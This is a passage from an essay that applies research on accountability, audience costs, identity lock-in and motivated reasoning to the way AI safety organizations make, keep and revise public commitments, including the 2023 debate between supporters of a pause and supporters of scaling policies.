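Process accountability did work better for sharing knowledge, since forecasters who had to explain their reasoning wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. The mixed system produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

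Both systems can go wrong in practice. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence agencies, warned that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. They also described division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services so that earnings would grow steadily, which hurt the company as a whole.

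The forecasters judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month. An AI safety organization gets no such score on its main question, whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. It can be held to account for smaller predictions, such as how many legislators will support a bill or whether a company will agree to outside testing. On the main question, it has to rely mostly on judging the process, which risks teaching staff which kinds of reasoning look good.

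### Publishing, applying for grants and answering critics

Applying the model to AI safety organizations requires inference. Tetlock and colleagues measured how complex people's thoughts were shortly before or after they took a position. They did not measure whether the thoughts were accurate, whether anyone later changed their mind, or how an organization behaved.

Suppose a campaign group announces that governments should ban companies from publishing the weights of their most capable AI systems, and then asks its researchers to analyse the question. The researchers know they will have to defend the announcement. The model predicts that they will find many reasons for the ban and give less thought to its costs. The ban could still be a good idea, but if the researchers would have written a favourable report either way, the report should not make anyone more confident in it. The prediction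 is weaker if the staff argued about the ban for months before announcing it, since they would have done much of their thinking before they were committed.

Applicants to a funder with well-known views may conform to its opinions about which risks matter and which strategies work. The experiment suggests that they may do so sincerely, by thinking the question through from the funder's point of view. If ten applicants then endorse the funder's strategy, the funder may mistake their endorsements for ten independent judgments when they are partly copies of its own. A funder can't make its published strategy unknown again, but on a new question it could ask grantees what they think before giving its own opinion.

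Much public criticism of an AI company comes after a decision. Critics ask the company to justify a model it has already released, and staff often know what those critics think and may doubt their good faith. These are close to the worst conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. The employees who draft the reply may become more convinced that the release was right, because they have spent a week collecting reasons for it. The same questions could have a different effect if knowledgeable reviewers asked them some weeks before a release and staff could not predict the reviewers' verdict.

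Criticism after a decision can still change what a company does. If the British politicians' open letter influenced Google, it may have done so by making another lapse more embarrassing, whether or not anyone at the company came to think the earlier decision was wrong.

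## The price of backing down in public

The embarrassment of a broken promise is part of its audience cost. Political scientists developed this idea to explain how governments make believable threats of war. Audience costs are useful there because they discourage bluffing, but they can also keep an organization in a position it no longer thinks is right.

### Why a costly retreat makes a threat believable

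A government can threaten war without intending to fight, so its opponents have reason to doubt its threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) argued that public threats are more convincing because leaders who back down lose support at home. In his model, two states confront each other in public, and each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The loss of support from backing down, which he calls an audience cost, grows as the confrontation continues.

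Suppose a war would leave a leader 3 units worse off than giving in. A leader who has made no threat gives in. But if the leader has made a public threat and would lose 5 units of support by backing down, fighting becomes the better option, and an opponent who understands this has a reason to concede.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) distinguish two effects of public threats in Fearon's theory. A public threat is evidence that the leader means to fight, since one who did not would be reluctant to risk the punishment for backing down. It can also lock the leader in by creating a new motive to fight. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can go to war over something neither originally thought was worth a war.

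Surprisingly, observable military strength has no direct effect in Fearon's model once a crisis has begun. The outcome then depends on which leader would lose more by retreating. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, because their voters can remove a leader who backs down.

### What the survey experiments found

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises, because leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid threats they might have to drop. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem by describing imaginary crises to survey respondents. In each one, a country invades its neighbour, and the American president either says the United States will stay out or threatens to intervene. The president then does nothing in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat.

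Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and the penalty grew if the president had escalated further before retreating. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent cited the president saying one thing and doing another. Researchers later ran a version of the experiment in seven democracies, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria, and found a penalty in every one.

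If people dislike inconsistency as such, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (*Backing Out or Backing In?*, 2015) tested this with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They called dropping a threat "backing out" and breaking a promise to stay out "backing in". Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed.

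| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out was 22 points less popular than one who stayed out as promised. One who promised to stay out and then intervened was 12 points less popular than one who carried out a threat to intervene. Both penalties disappeared when the president changed course because of new information. A president who dropped a threat for that reason was even 14 points more popular than one who had never made it.

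That reward may not be reliable. In an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, which Levy and colleagues followed, approval was 39 percent for a president who backed out after new information and 33 percent for one who had stayed out all along, a difference that could be due to chance. But in both experiments, new information reduced the penalty for backing down. A much weaker justification can also help. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could each reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and that even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

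The penalty for backing in is less certain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a summer 2021 repeat of Levy and colleagues' experiment. Respondents again punished a president who backed out, but they supported one who backed in at least as much as one who had been consistent. This casts doubt on the idea that people punish every kind of inconsistency. Levy and colleagues had already suggested that people might hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". The threat in their experiment named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had broken it.

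Leaders seem to lose very little approval when they back down from vague threats. In another survey experiment, 1,001 Americans read about a North Korean chemical attack on Okinawa that killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Some first read a presidential warning of an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, some read an explicit nuclear threat, and some read no threat. When the president then used only conventional weapons, the vague warning did not significantly reduce approval, but the explicit threat did.

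In a follow-up, people thought a nuclear strike was about as likely after the vague warning as after the explicit threat, which suggests they had understood the hint. They also disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons after the vague warning than of one who held back after it.

Like the president with the vague warning, an AI company that promises to "take appropriate measures" if a model proves dangerous can do almost anything later without being caught in a contradiction. But for the same reason, a government or a rival company would be unwise to rely on the promise.

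### Whether leaders really pay

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats that tied their hands, preferring to leave the time, place and nature of their response open. Those who wanted to retreat had plenty of excuses, such as saying that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a small step like boycotting the Olympics had carried out the threat.

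Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything. In 1898, for example, Britain and France faced each other over Fashoda, on the Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to the French, which seemed to commit him to standing firm. But the public was already furious with France, and his cabinet was pressing him to act. If he had retreated, the public might have been just as angry even if he had never published the letters.

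Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?* (2014) raises the same difficulty about trade agreements, since people care about the trade policy itself as well as whether their leader keeps a commitment. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos argues that audiences mainly punish incompetence, meaning failure to get the outcome they wanted or expected. In experiments with Nicholas Sambanis, he found that Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though those leaders could not have damaged America's reputation. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

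Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs may work best when nobody sees them, because they stop leaders from making empty threats. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) argued that Marc Trachtenberg's historical critique overlooked later versions of the theory and that many of its cases were unpersuasive. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders choose which threats to make, but point out that some threats still fail, and historians can then see what happens to the leader.

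It is also unclear whether opponents notice audience costs. Historians have questioned whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took account of the pressure on President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader demanding that the United States close a military base. Respondents expected the leader to be 28.6 points less popular at home after making an empty threat than after making no threat. They expected about the same drop for a dictator as for an elected leader, which does not fit Fearon's view that democracies have an advantage.

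These surveys show that people disapprove of an empty threat when someone points it out to them. Snyder and Borghard suspect that real news coverage makes the broken threat much less prominent. The surveys also don't separate objections to a leader breaking their word very well from disagreement about the policy or doubts about the leader's ability. An organization considering a reversal should therefore ask whether its supporters still want the old policy and whether changing it will make the organization look incompetent, since these may matter more than the inconsistency itself.

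### Trust in people who stay the course

Someone who stops a failing project can lose trust even if they never promised to finish it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested this after executives in their classes defended escalation. The executives said that abandoning commitments is politically damaging, which the standard models leave out. The experiments used a scenario much like Arkes and Blumer's, in which a company has almost finished developing a product when a rival launches a better one.

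In the first experiment, 429 people rated a chief executive who either finished the product or cut the company's losses. They rated the one who finished it higher on integrity and benevolence, but not significantly higher on ability. They also rated that executive as funnier, so some of the effect may reflect general liking.

In the second experiment, 602 people each received a small bonus in real money and could send any part of it to a partner, who had supposedly decided whether to finish the product. The researchers tripled the money sent, and the partner could return some of it. Participants entrusted 29 percent more to partners who had continued with the failing product than to those who had stopped.

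The third experiment suggests that this trust was partly justified. Among 1,589 people who made the decision themselves, those who continued then chose to return 35 percent of the money on average, compared with 31 percent for those who stopped. Some knew that their partner would see the decision and might send more or less money because of it, while others knew that it would stay private. Being observed made no detectable difference to whether people continued. If half of people would continue in private, the results are compatible with anything from about 46 to 57 percent continuing in public.

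This conflicts with an older claim that publicity drives escalation because people want to save face. Dorison and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Brockner, Rubin and Lang in support of that claim, along with Fox and Staw's simulation of insecure managers facing a resistant board. But the observers in Dorison and colleagues' own experiment were strangers with a little money to send, who had not opposed the project and could not fire anyone. Being watched may matter little in itself, and people may escalate when they would have to admit failure to critics who control their jobs. The evidence against a general effect of being watched is stronger, because it comes from a much larger, preregistered experiment, while the evidence about powerful critics comes mainly from an old simulation with students.

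Dorison and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people have learned that others admire persistence and so persist even when nobody is watching. If so, letting a director decide in private whether to close a programme would not make closing it any easier. Funders and boards would help more by giving directors credit for stopping at the right time. However, the research tested single exchanges for small sums, and a funder who has worked with a director for years has better grounds for trust than one decision about one project.

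### Who can punish an AI safety organization

*Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines an audience as the people who pay attention to an issue and can punish a government over it. On an obscure issue, these are mostly interest groups and a few well-informed citizens, and ordinary voters join them as the issue becomes more prominent. Many commitments by AI safety organizations are still obscure. Few voters could describe a company's safety framework, so the people who would notice a change to it are mainly donors, staff, allied groups and interested legislators.

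When an AI safety organization backs down in public, donors can refuse the next grant, and staff can resign, especially if they accepted lower pay because they believed in the organization's position. Allied groups can leave a coalition or stop sharing what they know. A legislator who has defended the organization's proposal in parliament will look foolish if the organization drops it, and may not agree to another meeting. The survey experiments are little help in estimating how large these losses would be, because a respondent loses nothing by disapproving of an imaginary president, whereas a donor or employee who leaves gives up a way of working on a problem they care about.

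Campaign groups differ from states in several ways. Citizens belong to a country whatever its policy, but many members of a campaign group joined because of its demand. These members resemble the British public during the Fashoda crisis, who wanted a hard line before Salisbury committed himself to one. If the group softens its demand, they will probably object to the new policy as well as to the inconsistency, so a good apology for the change will not satisfy them.

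A president also answers to millions of voters, while a small nonprofit may get most of its income from one funder. The nonprofit's audience cost could be close to zero if that funder agrees with its change of position, or large enough to close the organization if the funder does not.

AI companies also have investors and customers, who may prefer an early release to a kept safety promise. A company might therefore gain more support than it loses by breaking its word. Public reactions to Anthropic's changes to its policy and to other organizations' reversals are more direct evidence on this than surveys about war.

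An international crisis may be over in days or weeks, but a promise about AI may have to last for years while the technology changes. New information is bound to emerge in that time, so an organization that wants to break its promise will always have some to cite. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the researchers told respondents about the new information and said that military experts agreed. A company's supporters usually hear about new information from the company and may have no way to examine the evidence.

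### The trade-off between firm and revisable promises

An invented example shows why a larger audience cost is not always better. Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise is worth 10 units if it remains sensible and the company keeps it, but at some point the company will be able to gain 4 units by breaking it.

The promise may also become harmful, with probability q, perhaps because the test turns out to block safer models and let worse ones through. Keeping the promise would then reduce the company's payoff by 12 units. Breaking it reduces the payoff by c, the audience cost, whatever the reason.

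If the promise remains sensible, the company keeps it only when c is greater than 4. If the promise becomes harmful, the company chooses the smaller loss, 12 for keeping it or c for breaking it. So when c is greater than 4, the promise is worth (1 − q) × 10 minus q times the smaller of 12 and c. When c is 4 or less, the first term is 0. This leaves out any gain from giving in to temptation, because the purpose is to value the promise.

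| Audience cost (c) | Value if q = 0.2 | Value if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5.6 | −3.2 |

With an audience cost of 2, the promise is worthless because the company will break it as soon as it is tempted. With an audience cost of 5, the company resists the temptation but can still abandon the promise if it becomes harmful. With an audience cost of 20, the company keeps even a harmful promise. That is a modest disadvantage if the promise will probably remain sensible. But such a promise is worth making only if its chance of becoming harmful (q) is below about 45 percent, so at q = 0.6 the company would do better to promise nothing. With an audience cost of 5, the limit is about 67 percent.

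The middle row looks best partly because the example fixes the temptation at 4. If competition later raised it to 6, an audience cost of 5 would no longer keep the company from breaking its promise. At q = 0.2, that promise would be worth −1.0, while the promise with an audience cost of 20 would still be worth 5.6. An organization that expects much stronger temptation in future therefore has a reason to make its promises harder to break than they need to be today, even though it may get stuck with a bad promise.

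The company could do better still if the audience's penalty depended on why it broke the promise. Suppose the penalty were 20 when the company was giving in to temptation, but only 2 when the promise had become harmful. The promise would then be worth 7.6 at q = 0.2, where the best value in the table is 7.0, and 2.8 at q = 0.6, where the best is 1.0. The experiments on new information suggest that audiences will make this distinction, but audiences also seem willing to accept a leader's assurance alone that backing down is in the national interest. If the company can pass off temptation as new information, the penalty is 2 in both cases and the promise is worthless again. To prevent this, the audience needs a way to check the company's reasons independently.

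## When a position becomes part of an identity

People who fear an audience can change their minds privately and keep quiet about it. Identity lock-in is harder to escape because people who give up the position would lose their place in a group or their picture of themselves, even if nobody was watching. A campaigner who comes to doubt the campaign has to leave or keep working with friends whose cause they no longer share. Both options are unpleasant, which gives campaigners a reason to avoid the doubts in the first place.

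### How agreement turns into membership

The process can begin with a single public statement. Suppose a research group with 20 staff announces that it supports an approach to AI safety that 12 of them favour and 8 doubt. Each year half of the remaining doubters leave, and the group replaces them with people who applied because they liked the announcement. After one year 16 of the 20 support the approach, after two years 18, and after three years 19. Support has risen from 60 to 95 percent without anyone changing their mind. Funders can speed this up by giving money to groups they already agree with.

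Staff at an AI safety organization make friends with each other, learn skills that are most useful if the organization's approach is right, and find their next jobs through people they met at work. A report that the approach is failing then also implies that their friends are wrong and that their experience is worth less than they thought. They may feel that accepting the report would make them outsiders, even if no colleague has threatened to exclude anyone.

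Experiments have tested parts of this sequence, mostly on students who were strangers to each other. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) compared private and public commitment. Its 101 students judged which of three lines was as long as a given line. Each student made 18 judgments with the lines in view and 18 from memory. The task was easy, but on 12 judgments in each set, three other people appeared to agree on a wrong answer, so each student had 24 chances to follow them into an error.

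In one version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while the experimenters controlled the lights that supposedly showed the other people's answers. Some students wrote down their own judgment before seeing any lights.

| What students wrote first | Average errors in the others' direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 |
| A judgment on an erasable pad, which they then wiped | 3.90 |
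| A judgment on unsigned paper, which they later threw away | 1.37 |
| A judgment on signed paper, which they handed in | 1.38 |

Writing a judgment on an erasable pad that nobody else would see reduced these errors by about a third, and writing it on paper and signing it reduced them by about three quarters. Unsigned paper worked as well as signed paper, and Deutsch and Gerard suspected this was because students felt that someone might still read it. The evidence for private commitment is thin because each condition had only 11 to 13 students and the pad's effect was barely significant. The pad also stopped students from misremembering their first impression, which could account for part of its effect.

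Group membership had the opposite effect, making students much more likely to conform. Deutsch and Gerard told another 15 students that they belonged to one of 20 groups, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students made an average of 12.47 errors by following the others, more than twice as many as students who had no group and wrote nothing. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, whom they could neither see nor talk to.

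These students had no identity at stake in judging lines, but Gollwitzer, Wicklund and Hilton (1982) studied people who were committed to an identity such as journalist or guitarist. The researchers asked them to write an essay supporting that description of themselves, for others to read, and interrupted half of them before they could finish. Later, in a different setting, everyone listed mistakes they had made in the same field. Those who had finished their essays admitted mistakes more readily. *Your Money or Your Self-Esteem* (2006) reports that threats to people's egotism make them more likely to get trapped in costly, losing ventures. If this also holds for campaigners, calling them frauds will make it harder for them to admit that a campaign failed.

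### The failed prophecy and its critics

The best-known account of believers resisting evidence is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When no saucers came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel, and try to reduce, when their beliefs or actions conflict. Converts would reassure the members that they had been right.

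*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes most of this account, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines from the time. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and a magazine printed it in September. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. Martin told the editor of another magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 later volumes of her teachings defends the prediction.

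The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and could not "afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message cancelling the flood. Laughead had recently lost his job for promoting the prophecy, so his reply vividly describes lock-in, but he was trying to comfort a researcher who was only pretending to lose his faith.

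Kelly has strong evidence of the earlier recruiting and the researchers' interference, but weaker evidence of what the members believed afterwards, because people may stop talking about an embarrassing prediction before they stop believing it. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. They and Martin continued to believe in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, said their commitment to UFO belief had deepened.

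The case is therefore poor evidence that a failed prediction makes believers more zealous. Kelly summarises studies of other groups that predicted an apocalypse, and these generally found that failure weakened recruitment or conviction. Martin's group does suggest that people can drop a prediction and keep the identity behind it. An AI safety group could similarly stop mentioning a failed forecast but keep the strategy based on it.

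### Testing cognitive dissonance

Psychologists have tested dissonance in many experiments unrelated to Martin's group. In a common one, students write arguments for a policy they oppose. According to the theory, students who freely agreed to write should change their opinion more than those who were told to write, because the students who agreed have no outside excuse for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and included 3,822 in the main analysis. Some participants wrote in favour of an unwelcome university policy, such as higher tuition fees, and others wrote about something neutral. Among those who wrote in favour of the policy, average support for it afterwards was 2.60 for people free to refuse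 and 2.66 for people told to write, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The study they were replicating had found a difference of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each condition.

Defenders of the theory blame the experiment's design. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, argue that even people in the low-choice condition, who were told to write, felt moderately free to refuse, which would explain why they changed their attitudes too. They also cite reanalyses in which people who felt freer changed more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. In nine previous studies, people in the low-choice condition had felt even freer, yet researchers took the results as support for the theory. People with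 strong opinions might also feel less free and change less, which would produce the correlation without any dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues still accept that their experiment tested only one method and did not disprove the theory.

Both sides agree that writing the arguments changed people's attitudes. Participants who wrote in favour of the unwelcome policy ended up less opposed to it than those who wrote about something else, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. An employee who joins a campaign with mixed feelings and drafts its leaflets may therefore come to agree with its position, either through dissonance or because they have spent so much time thinking of reasons for it. The experiment measured attitudes straight after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasts.

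### The pause and scaling-policy camps of 2023

In 2023, people who feared a catastrophe from AI disagreed about how to prevent one. Some wanted to immediately pause the development of more powerful systems, as an open letter had demanded that March. Others supported scaling policies like Anthropic's RSP, under which a company would pause only if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. The two sides argued on online forums that autumn, soon after the RSP came out.

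An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy argued that such policies were a better way to get a pause than campaigning for one. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to adopt that condition. Companies would also agree more readily to give up possible future gains than to stop work immediately. Once most of them had made such promises, governments could impose the same rules on the rest. The researcher welcomed pause campaigns for building public support but thought they lacked a coherent policy.

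Critics replied that Anthropic had not yet worked out what safeguards it would need for the most dangerous models. They also objected that companies could abandon their promises if a less careful rival seemed about to win the race, and that politicians might hear the word "responsible" and assume someone had dealt with the risks. Some critics wanted developers to prove to an outside body that it was safe to continue, because a company that judged its own safety would still face the same competitive pressure.

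Prominent supporters of scaling policies and prominent supporters of a pause both wanted binding regulation and thought that development should stop under some conditions. But the argument also became personal. One critic complained that a document promoting scaling policies had portrayed supporters of a moratorium as extreme. The critic also reported, without being convinced of it, that some people suspected the policies' supporters of deliberately weakening the debate. A pause supporter was enraged to read that companies did not know how to respond to calls for a pause, since the demand was simply to stop building bigger systems.

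Jobs and personal ties also made it harder to change sides. The Anthropic researcher worked for the company whose policy was in dispute. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy who was helping to get scaling policies adopted was married to Anthropic's president. Both disclosed these connections, which do not make their arguments wrong. Someone who works for a group with "pause" in its name would find it similarly hard to conclude that a pause is a bad idea.

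Even so, some people held views from both camps. The Open Philanthropy co-founder wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately and stop building more of the most useful hardware. He supported scaling policies partly because he thought a campaign for a pause might win only a partial one, which could drive research to other countries or lead to a faster race later. He also thought somebody should be running such a campaign. A critic asked METR to acknowledge views like these more clearly in its explanation of scaling policies, and METR made some edits in that direction.

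The Anthropic researcher also conceded that one of their claims was probably too strong. They had written that tests could reliably establish what a model was capable of, and a critic had objected that people keep finding new techniques that reveal unexpected abilities in existing models. The researcher still considered the problem manageable.

How dangerous AI is, whether tests can detect the danger, and whether voluntary promises make laws more likely are separate questions. If people who agree on one nearly always agree on the others, they may be taking their answers from their camp. The Open Philanthropy co-founder agreed with many pause supporters about the danger and with their opponents about voluntary promises, so he, at least, did not take all his answers from one camp. We can learn little from his example about people who kept their doubts to themselves, whom lock-in would affect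 most.

In one exchange, a critic asked for evidence that any industry had made its voluntary standards much stricter within five years, and pointed out that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. The co-founder answered that individual companies often revise their policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. Both sides could check later revisions to see who was closer to the truth, whereas an argument about motives could go on indefinitely.

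### When loyalty protects a correct view

Shared identity can help people hold on to an unpopular position that is right. The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were doing an easy task, so their first judgments were usually correct, and those who had committed to them made fewer mistakes. Concern about advanced AI was a fringe interest for years before governments set up institutes to study the risks. People who worked on it then needed colleagues who took it seriously, because most people did not. A group whose members gave up whenever they were in the minority could not do this kind of work.

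But loyalty protects mistaken groups just as well. Stubbornness also looks wiser in hindsight than it is, because people remember the outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of the others. Kelly similarly argues that research on failed prophecies tends to overestimate how many religious groups survive them, because the survivors are easier to study. A group can't infer that it is right from famous examples of outsiders who were.

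A group can drop its support for a pause, or for scaling policies, and still be the same group if its members are loyal to the goal of reducing the danger from AI. This is much harder if they are loyal to the policy itself. Deutsch and Gerard thought that groups could also use social pressure to encourage independence, by expecting members to trust their own experience and say what they think. For example, members could write down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's, as the students with the erasable pads did. That would help a lone dissenter resist the majority, though it might also make the dissenter slower to accept that the majority was right.

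## Reading ambiguous results in one's own favour

Members who write down their own judgments before hearing anyone else's may still fall into motivated reading, which means interpreting evidence as support for the conclusion they want. Psychologists usually call this motivated reasoning. They find it hard to prove because people who start with different beliefs should interpret some evidence differently even without such a motive.

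### Where bias can enter

Suppose a campaign group holds a protest to win ministers over to a treaty, and no minister responds. The organisers might look for evidence only among friendly legislators. They might give a backbencher's warm email more weight than the ministers' silence. They might credit the protest with any good news it could have caused, but blame it for bad news only if nothing else could explain it. They might decide that the real purpose was to recruit volunteers, which went well. Each choice might be defensible, but the organisers make all of them after seeing the result.

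Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed research on how people choose, evaluate and remember information. On average, people remember welcome information slightly better and prefer to read it, but the results vary a lot between studies. Some people seek out opposing views in order to argue against them. The clearest evidence of bias is in how people evaluate information once they have it.

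Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. This uneven scrutiny can distort a conclusion even if every criticism is correct. Suppose a group has ten favourable reports and ten unfavourable ones, and three in each set contain a serious error. If it checks only the unfavourable reports and discards the flawed ones, it will be left with ten favourable reports and seven unfavourable ones.

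People can also change the standard of comparison. Hutmacher and colleagues describe research in which people compared politicians they disliked with how politicians should behave, and politicians they liked with how others actually behave. A campaign group could compare its own protest with other small protests, and a rival's protest with an ideal one.

### Fair searching, unfair weighing

Escalation researchers long believed that people responsible for a failing project look for information that supports it. Their main evidence was a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks, with 12 people in each condition. Those responsible for a failure preferred information about the project's past to information about its prospects. But the item they chose most often explained why earlier projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone might want to know before investing more.

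Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, pointed out this flaw and tested the belief in three experiments, using versions of Staw's case of a company with two divisions. In the second, 204 students learned that the division funded first was failing. They could then choose up to six expert reports to read from a set of 12, half of which recommended investing more in that division. To raise the stakes, the researchers told students who had chosen the division themselves that their photograph and decisions would appear at a scientific conference. Even these students chose about as many reports against reinvesting as in favour. The other two experiments also found no bias in the search for information.

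In the third experiment, students also rated the reports they had read for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise, on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had no investment decision to make. A positive score in the table means students favoured the reports recommending reinvestment more than these neutral raters did. In a fourth experiment, students could not choose what to read, and each received two reports in favour of reinvesting and two against.

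| Who made the first choice | Bias towards reinvesting | Amount reinvested, out of €20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: the student | 0.40 | €11.5 million |
| Experiment 3: someone else | −0.01 | €8.7 million |
| Experiment 4: the student | 0.17 | €10.1 million |
| Experiment 4: someone else | −0.31 | €7.7 million |

In both experiments, allowing for the difference in ratings reduced the statistical link between responsibility and reinvestment by about a third. So biased evaluation may explain part of the extra investment, but not most of it.

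Students may instead have decided to reinvest first and then rated the reports to match. To address this, Schultze and colleagues made some reports in the fourth experiment deliberately weak, including one that discussed the lack of stimulus from the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Students reinvested more when the favourable reports were well argued and less when the unfavourable ones were, so the reports did influence them. This makes it more plausible that biased ratings affected the decision, but doesn't prove it.

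The fourth experiment leaves it unclear which group was biased. The students who had made the first choice were close to neutral, and the others leaned towards withdrawing. Schultze and colleagues suggested raising both groups' scores by 0.22, because the neutral raters had thought slightly better of the unfavourable reports. But the scores already seem to account for this, since they measure differences from the neutral raters. It is safer to conclude that people responsible for a project and people who inherit it differ in how they read the same reports, by a little under half a point on a ten-point scale, and that an organization's outside critics may not be the neutral ones.

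### Unclear feedback and Bowen's dilemma

In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality on Escalation of Commitment*, Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had participants repeatedly decide how much money to spend on marketing a software product. Some at first got clear feedback, while others got feedback they could interpret in more than one way. Then everyone got bad results. Only those whose early feedback had been unclear increased their spending. Half of each group had also received a standard for judging the feedback, which reduced escalation.

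The experiment tested a theory by Michael Bowen, a management researcher who objected to treating persistence as an error. *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (Bowen, 1987) treats the decision whether to continue as a dilemma. Typically, a project is doing worse than its managers hoped, but not badly enough to make withdrawal the obvious choice. The managers can't tell whether it is failing or just starting slowly, and continuing may be a reasonable way to find out.

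A bad month is weaker evidence of failure when results are noisier. Suppose a product worth keeping earns $110 on average for every $100 spent, a failing one earns $90, and this month the product earns $80. If monthly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, that result is about 55 times as likely from a failing product as from one worth keeping. If the standard deviation is $50, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, and the managers would need 25 such months for equally strong evidence.

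*The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation in which managers invested beyond the point where benefits equalled costs, although none of them made a decision error. Bowen's *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes* describes the view that apparent managerial errors may come from the analysts' own assumptions. An analyst who knows how a project ended can easily see warnings that its managers could not reliably distinguish from noise.

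Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's results fit Bowen's theory, but they also fit motivated reading, because unclear evidence is easier to interpret in one's own favour. Clear evidence leaves less room for either explanation. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied the Partygate scandal over gatherings in the British prime minister's offices during Covid restrictions. After a video about the scandal came out unexpectedly during a national survey, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower.

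An organization can check whether it is really responding to noise by looking at how it treats good results. If one month of results is too noisy to count against a strategy, it is also too noisy to count in its favour. Managers who dismiss only the bad months can't use Bowen's argument to defend themselves. The argument is also weaker if they could easily get clearer evidence and choose not to.

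### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the best-known experiment on biased reading. The researchers gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, a tendency called biased assimilation. They also reported that the evidence had strengthened their original views, so the two sides seemed to have moved further apart.

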